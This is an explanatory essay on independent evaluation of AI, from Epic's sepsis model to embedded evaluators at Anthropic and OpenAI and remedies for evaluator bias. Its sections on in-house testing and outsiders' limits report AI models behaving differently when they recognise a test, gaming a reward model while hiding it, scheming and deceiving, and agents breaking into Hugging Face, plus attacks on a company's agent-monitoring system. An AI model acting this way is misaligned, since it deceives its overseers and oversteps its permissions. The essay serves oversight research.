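Epic, an American company whose software holds the records of a large share of US hospital patients, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without FDA review. Epic measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

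In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their own test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which it said customers should do before using it.

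The gap between 0.8 and 0.63 has at least two possible explanations. Epic may have measured the model in a way that inflated its score, or Michigan's patients may be harder to predict. Later studies suggest that both factors matter.

A second Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, tested the model on the same patients but varied which predictions counted. The model scored 0.87 when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the model can use those orders in its predictions. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from doctors who already suspected it.

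Epic's figures range from 0.62 to 0.87, so differences in timing could account for the whole gap. Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, could also account for it. Neither choice is dishonest. Billing codes are easy to collect, and someone who sees the model as part of normal hospital care may not see why late predictions are a problem. But a prediction that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics is no use to her as an early warning.

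A model's measured performance also depends on the patients. Patrick Lyons and colleagues ran the model at nine hospitals in one American network and got AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. The same people used the same method at every hospital, so researcher bias can't easily explain the spread. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Even when a model is equally good at recognising sepsis everywhere, a larger share of its alerts are right where sepsis is common. At the miss and false-alarm rates from the first Michigan study, roughly one alert in eight is right if 7% of patients have sepsis, but one in three would be right if 20% did.

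To find out why its result differs from the developer's, a hospital can rerun the developer's exact method on its own patients. If this reproduces the developer's high score, the method explains the difference; otherwise, the patients or the hospital's equipment probably do. In 2022, Epic revised its sepsis model, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

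Models that read medical images also tend to be less accurate on data from elsewhere. In 2022 Alice Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 models tested on such data. Seventy (81%) did worse on it, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same team usually reported both scores, so harsher outside evaluators don't explain most of these drops. Some of the loss occurs because luck inflates any score chosen as the best of several, and that luck doesn't carry over to new data.

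Shortcuts that nobody on the team noticed can also inflate developers' results. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model trained on chest X-rays could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% at another. A model could therefore score well on pooled images partly by recognising the hospital, and then do worse at a new one. The developers' test would be accurate for the hospitals it included, but even honest developers could not have found the problem without images from elsewhere.

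More recent work suggests that regulators often don't ask for such evidence. In 2025 Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Only 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 2.4% of those studies were randomised trials. The same year, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, but the lack of validation may not be the cause, because companies that skip it may also be less careful in other ways.

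Some independent tests of commercial AI systems have had good results. Kristina Lång of Lund University led a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without Transpara, a commercial AI system. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening with AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two radiologists, without significantly more false alarms. Extra detections can include harmless cancers, so the team also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Because the difference was small, they claimed only that AI was no worse.

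General chatbots have done worse when members of the public use them than when tested alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave three language models ten written medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Then 1,298 members of the public worked through the same cases, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. People with one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the group using their usual methods. Chatbot users left out symptoms when they described the case, and often failed to pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The models are now old, but the drop did not come from a biased examiner or from different illnesses.

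## Can an evaluator have an insider's knowledge and stay independent?

An AI company's staff can look inside a model, examine its training data and retrain it if something is wrong, while outsiders can usually only talk to it. An independent evaluator may therefore be less biased than the company's staff but still produce a worse evaluation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying a compromise in which an outsider, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

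### The case for testing in-house

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. People who hold the weights can watch the calculation and interfere with it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's answers sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found activity inside the model that accompanied this apparent recognition of a test, suppressed it and reran the tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some of them. An outsider who could only send messages might have noticed the remarks but couldn't have run that experiment.

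In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps an evaluator to have access to a model's weights and training data. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring system used in its training, even where this made its answers worse for the user, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

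Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, since the fourth may have been unlucky or less skilled. The result also supports giving evaluators access rather than employing them, because an outsider with the same files might have done just as well.

Employees remember how the model was developed and can change it, advantages that files alone can't give an outside evaluator. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic's staff were finding that early versions also obeyed harmful instructions too easily. They traced part of this problem to a set of training examples that somebody had accidentally left out, and restored it. Apollo could hardly have looked for the missing examples, even though it could find bad behaviour in the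 model.

Insiders are also faster. A developer can test each version of a model during training, whereas METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. But a rushed launch can shorten insiders' testing too. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days for both its own staff and outsiders. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

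### What outsiders miss

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Such testers would also never see how a company uses a model internally before releasing it, whether its monitoring software covers every use, or whether anyone acts on the alerts.

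Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the argument. Apollo may also exaggerate the contrast. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Even so, an outsider who gets one early version for two weeks doesn't see the training run or the inside of the company.

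Two short visits give some idea of what an outsider can find with better access. In March 2026 a METR staff member published the results of three weeks spent attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises revealed several new weaknesses. The companies' engineers knew these systems far better than the visitors, but had either missed the weaknesses or not yet looked for them.

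An evaluator also needs the resources to analyze the information it receives. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, some millions of tokens long, so it had to use AI models to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the investigators repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of credits for AI models. OpenAI agreed to each increase, but a company that wanted a shallower investigation could have refused.

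### Outsiders' own conflicts

An evaluator who is not on the developer's payroll can still have a stake in the result. Some outside evaluators are paid by the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic funds the work directly, and Accenture was already the largest corporate user of its programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt its own sales as well as Anthropic's.

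Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, which is a real qualification. The two companies also expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Arthur Andersen could also have survived losing Enron, but that did little to restrain the partners who ran the account. Anthropic acknowledged the problem with payment and would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither arrangement exists yet.

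Nonprofit evaluators mostly refuse fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment that autumn, according to Bot Mutiny, though it accepted free tokens. It doesn't appear to be short of money, with about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. But it can get access to unreleased models only from their developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later. Even without a threat, an evaluator with two equally worrying findings might push harder on the one that annoys the developer less.

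Others may hope for a job with a developer, since most people who can evaluate an advanced model could also earn a good salary at a company that builds one. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But the prospect of a job can also make people stricter. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had on the whole pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Which of these applies to AI evaluators probably depends on whether companies hire the people who found the most faults, and there is no good data on that.

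METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised the candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. Gyges argued that under the rules that bind accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic altogether. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

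The last of these objections is plainly right. The first is harder to assess. METR's reviews have repeatedly found fault with Anthropic's arguments, which one wouldn't expect from a captured evaluator, but a friendly evaluator can still find faults and be more forgiving about what they imply.

Evaluators and safety staff also tend to have similar fears, and many of them came to the subject because they worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This gives them a reason to judge catastrophic risks strictly. But an outsider with the same outlook will tend to choose the same tests as the developer and leave the same gaps, such as environmental impact and unequal performance, which developers now report thinly. Evaluators with a different outlook are hard to find while so few people can do the work. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there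 are too few qualified people to staff the auditing bodies that some lawmakers want.

METR has claimed less for its work than some of its admirers have. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". The post predates METR's move into Anthropic's offices.

### Evaluators inside the company

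Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help criminals and some, such as details of training, would help competitors. An evaluator who sees the secret evidence can tell the public whether the company's conclusions follow from it. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, meaning that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description less well than METR does.

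OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The terms vary, and the most detailed public ones are for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the source for the terms in the right-hand column below. For METR, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment, and 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) compares the team's access with that of Anthropic's own staff.

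| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve |
| For how long | Continuing | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Almost everything that Anthropic's own risk-assessment team can use | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents |
| Who pays | No fee for the autumn assessment. Anthropic provides tokens, equipment and desks | No fee. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks |
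| What the company may remove | Certain non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus every result on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What readers learn about removals | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether a finding depended on it | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

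Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff may ask for more access during the study, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report, so a body with formal authority over the company will see what the public doesn't, although the committee is part of the organisation under review.

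The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term. At least one of the models Transluce will examine is internal-only, and an outsider can see unreleased models only from inside the company. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The other three organisations have different jobs:

- Apollo Research has put together a team of six to spend four months on whether models try to undermine human control over them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
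- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and those researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that Goodfire's role resembled contract work. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal can be read as a sign of independence or as a reminder that OpenAI might make another offer. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and called all four good choices, but considered Altman's promise unmet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers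 worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

The general rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. They also let OpenAI ask assessors to redact confidential material and delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the model goes on sale in the meantime. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential, calling it "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

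Adan and colleagues propose a stricter test of independence than whether the evaluator controls its own text. They ask whether evaluators can choose what to examine without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model to the next, and be adversarial without risking their access. Transluce can neither choose what to examine without approval nor publish without restriction. METR's position at Anthropic is better on choosing what to examine and continuing between models, but every part of it still depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

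### METR's reviews under the old and new terms

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic within about two weeks of each other, under different terms. Anthropic still had its veto over the review of 20 October but removed nothing. In the other set, Jurkovic and colleagues, who had no embedded access, made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The 11-week assessment published on 5 November was much larger. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. This time Anthropic couldn't veto the result, but it could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence.

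The stricter contract therefore produced the less censored document, probably because the October reviewers had seen little worth hiding, while the November team had seen a great deal. An evaluator with deeper access will usually have more secrets in its report, so deeper access can leave readers with less evidence to check for themselves.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. Readers can't check that explanation without seeing the missing passages. But METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The arrangement also didn't stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the company's warning threshold.

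Reviewers who face no veto have one less reason to write a mild first draft, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR has less reason to want a particular answer, so its friendships and its need for access matter a great deal.

### Examiners who live in the bank

Amodei and Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners stationed inside large American banks. Those examiners have a poor reputation for independence, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

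Chiodo and Edwards have warned that embedded evaluators risk cultural capture, in which people gradually adopt the outlook of those they are supposed to check. The law professor James Kwak, who wrote about cultural capture among financial regulators after the 2008 crisis, thought it worked through identity, status and relationships. Even without a bribe or a job offer, regulators are more easily persuaded by people who seem to be on their side, who are successful or whom they know. A researcher from a small nonprofit who is embedded at a famous AI company could be susceptible to all three influences.

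In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the banks at the centre of the financial crisis, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong. Beim and colleagues interviewed about two dozen of its staff, who described examiners as too deferential to the banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff also said examiners were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Managers wanted consensus, so strong findings became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy.

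Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution after a disaster, with no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices. Part of the problem was also internal to the Fed. An examiner who fears her boss there might be just as timid if she worked from the Fed's own offices.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists and put more senior staff inside the banks. One recruit, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined in late 2011, worked on the supervision of Goldman Sachs, and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in September 2014.

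In the best-known recordings, the examiners discuss a deal in which Goldman temporarily held some shares for the Spanish bank Santander, apparently to help the bank satisfy its regulator. Segarra's superior called the deal "legal but shady" and planned to press Goldman about it, but he raised it only mildly when they met. Afterwards one of the examiners worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

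If Fed examiners with a legal right to a bank's information still felt they had to keep the bank friendly, evaluators who are inside an AI company by invitation must feel that pressure more. Segarra also said that her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so it never decided who was right. Recordings that one employee chose to make and keep can't show how examiners behaved in general.

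More supervision seems to make banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from examiners, with banks of similar size that rank lower because their districts have bigger banks. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, so the supervisor's own staff found that supervision works. The study also looked only at the amount of supervision, not at where the examiners sat.

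Bank examiners, unlike METR, can order the institutions they examine to change, but they may be slow to do so. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners' reports are also confidential by law, so the public can't judge them. METR can publish its conclusions but has almost no other power.

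### Inspectors who have to move on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and its safeguards are more useful to copy. A plant must give its resident inspectors an office and immediate access to the site, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector is on the way. The plant's owner pays for the inspection through fees the commission sets, but can't choose the inspector. The commission forbids its staff to own shares in the companies they regulate. It has long limited a resident's stay at one plant to seven years, which still gives the inspector time to learn the plant.

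A time limit doesn't help if the inspector doesn't recognise what she sees. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors knew of some symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging with rust and boric acid, but had not realised what they meant. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the commission should have found the corrosion and had relied on incomplete information about the plant. The inspectors may have grown used to filters that clogged every few days, or they may have lacked experience.

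Seven years would be a very long stay at an AI company, where the models change every few months. Nobody has measured how quickly evaluators there gain an insider's knowledge or begin to identify with the company. Research on auditors suggests that knowledge takes two or three years to build up, but capture can take three weeks if the supervisor who spoke to Beim was right.

### What may employees tell an evaluator?

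Much of what an embedded evaluator learns will come from conversation. An engineer might mention over lunch that a certain test never worked properly, a problem nobody wrote down. The evaluator will hear such things only if employees feel free to talk.

On 9 October 2026, six days before Anthropic announced METR's arrival, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the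 three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the rules said. A company that lets evaluators in has good reason to control how its secrets are shared, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the effect on other staff may be much the same whichever account is correct. For an engineer who doesn't know exactly where the three went wrong, the obvious way to stay safe is to tell METR as little as possible.

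Five weeks later, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo set a written limit on the use of such conversations. Apollo may not publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is partly sensible, since employees can be mistaken and casual remarks are poor evidence. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what an embedded evaluator can publish from its most candid source. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

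Federal rules forbid nuclear plants from punishing workers who report safety problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a similar law protects bank employees who report possible violations to banking regulators. California's SB 53 protects some AI company staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not extend that protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that the company declined, but it may have to leave out what the employee said.

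## Which arrangements reduce the bias?

A developer that evaluates its own model chooses the tests, runs them, selects any outside evaluator, pays for the work and decides what to publish. Most remedies give control of one of these steps to someone else, or make the developer decide on it before the results arrive. Disclosing the conflict is cheaper and more popular, but it leaves the developer in control of all five steps.

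### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another volunteer who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers earned more for high guesses, the researchers told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

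Telling guessers about their advisers' incentive made the advice worse. Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested about $20 a jar when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew about it. Guessers discounted the advice more after the warning, but by less than the advisers had raised it. The researchers thought some advisers exaggerated because they expected a discount, while others felt freer to mislead someone who had received fair warning.

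In later experiments, disclosure worked better under some conditions. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that it reduced bias when recipients of the advice could also punish the adviser. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found in 2010 that disclosure's harmful effect weakened when players gained experience and had a reputation to protect. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it refused more often.

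That last result is a good reason to make outside evaluators disclose their fees and shareholdings, since they can avoid having any. A developer, however, always has a stake in its own model. It does have a reputation to protect, but while coin-guessers can learn the jar's true value, readers of a risk report may never find out how dangerous the model was.

### Fixing the tests before anyone sees a score

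A stake in the result and a commitment to earlier choices both introduce much of their bias after a score arrives, when people look for reasons to accept or dismiss it. A team can limit this by writing down its decisions before it runs the evaluation. It would specify the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader, the threshold and which flaws would be serious enough to set a result aside. Kalkar and colleagues want outside evaluators to record such a plan before testing, justify any change and report unplanned findings separately.

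Before running its influence-campaign test, Anthropic could have decided whether the use of simulated targets would make a high score inconclusive. Before surveying 16 of its employees, it could also have committed to asking follow-up questions of everyone or no one.

Evidence from medicine supports making researchers register their main outcome in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published after 2000, when registration was required. Registration may not explain all of this large drop, because ordinary care had also improved, making it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

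Researchers don't always keep to their plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had said they would measure, and only nine matched. The others dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Someone therefore needs to compare the final report with the plan.

AI developers could also cheat on preregistration more easily than drug companies, which can't secretly run a trial that takes years and then register it. A benchmark may take only an afternoon, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the plan was written before the first run. It would help if developers deposited the plan with an outsider before the model finished training, and if the outsider kept the questions until test day.

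Planning tests in advance does little to reduce the bias that comes from familiarity. The engineer who expects the model to invent test runs only in long sessions will plan to test long sessions. A plan can also go out of date, because the chosen test may turn out to be saturated. Developers could decide beforehand how to handle this, for example by treating the threshold as crossed unless another test rules it out. They should still act on findings the plan didn't anticipate. For example, OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, but they had no planned way to measure this.

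### Who runs and grades the tests

Hiding which model wrote an answer makes it harder for graders to favour their employer's. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 medical trials in which two sets of assessors had judged the same patients, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured by odds ratios. Because the patients and treatments were the same, the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the assessors.

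A developer could introduce blind grading with little effort by removing the models' names and mixing the new model's transcripts with those of older and rival models. Blind grading counters bias from a grader's stake in the result, earlier commitments and loyalty to colleagues, but only at the scoring stage. It fails if graders recognise the model's style, which is likely for people who read its output every day and for AI graders from the same model family. Staff could also describe a test's weaknesses before seeing the score, as some physicists settle their analysis before seeing the result.

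Blind graders still report to someone, and an evaluation team that answers to the board has less to fear from a bad result than one that answers to the executive in charge of the launch. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied large American banks and reported in 2013 that those with stronger and more independent risk managers before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint strong risk managers, so the independence may not have been the cause. Changing who evaluators report to also doesn't remove their financial stake if they own shares in the company.

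Rotating staff addresses the bias that comes from earlier commitments and familiarity. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank in Argentina that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon reported more bad news, and their reports were more accurate. The researchers attribute this to officers finding it less embarrassing to report their own bad loans than to have a successor find them. Auditors showed the same pattern before a mandatory change of firm. An AI company could get some of the benefit by telling evaluators that a colleague will reinterpret their results at the next release. However, that colleague would know less about the tests and would still work for the company.

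Giving the tests to outsiders removes the employer's direct influence, but different people can write and run a test. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways to develop evaluations: a government can write them itself, work with contractors, give grants to third parties or leave the job to AI companies. They propose nine criteria for deciding who is able and suited to do it. A test written by a government laboratory could fill gaps caused by the developer's familiarity with its own system, even if the developer ran the test. But the developer would still decide how much effort to put into eliciting the dangerous behaviour from the model.

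Researchers have barely begun to test whether outside assessments of AI are more accurate than developers' own. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment procedure with interview questions and a scoring guide. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The procedure was usable and revealed problems, but two cases can't show whether an outsider would judge an advanced model more accurately than its developer would.

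### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

The experiment in Gujarat changed both who chose the pollution auditors and who paid them, so its results can't separate the two effects. The history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. When Standard & Poor's began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise was concentrated among bonds that brought higher fees or were of lower quality, where the agency had more reason to please the companies.

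Letting a company choose its evaluator adds to the bias that comes from paying for the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues recall how banks before the 2008 crisis took their mortgage securities to another rating agency if the first refused the top grade. Competition between agencies can make this worse, because their customers want good ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

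Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can get a mistaken pass by trying evaluators until one passes its model. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model. If someone assigns one of them, the model passes 10% of the time. If the developer can try all five and show only a pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. A public register of every evaluation a developer starts, including those it abandons, would expose most of this selective reporting.

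Laws often forbid fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator addresses this financial influence. It doesn't address friendships between evaluators and the developer's staff, and evaluators and staff could become more familiar with each other if the same evaluator kept getting the job.

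### Who decides what becomes public

Publishing every test run would make it hard to present the best of many tries as a typical result. The testing software could record each run in a log that the team can't edit. Most readers would not want thousands of entries, so the report could give the number of runs and the spread of scores, and an outside checker could have access to the full log.

Antidepressant trials suggest that companies are more open about their results when they know others can see the complete list of trials. In 2022 Erick Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison of published trials with the American regulator's files, using newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported about half of the trials that had not gone well, compared with three of 36 in the older set. Registration rules had become stricter in between, but journals had also changed, and reporting was still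 far from complete.

A developer can get around a publication rule by calling an unwelcome run a pilot or a software check. Some results also shouldn't be public, because they would help someone build a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose several levels of publication. The company and a supervisory body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, what it concluded and what limits applied. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

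This weakens a redaction right, because someone with authority over the evaluator sees the missing passages. But readers then have to trust the supervisor.

### The rules as they stand

American lawmakers have become interested in independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Europe relies on a code that companies sign voluntarily.

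| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who selects and pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year for large developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | A company that wants one may hire and pay a verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | No | Ordinary fees from the audited company are allowed |
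| Connecticut's pilot | Law since spring 2026 | No | Typically the developer, from up to five approved bodies |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | Typically the developer, from licensed bodies |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Usually, for signatories' riskiest models | The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code sets up no separate fund |

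None of the six assigns an evaluator to a developer.

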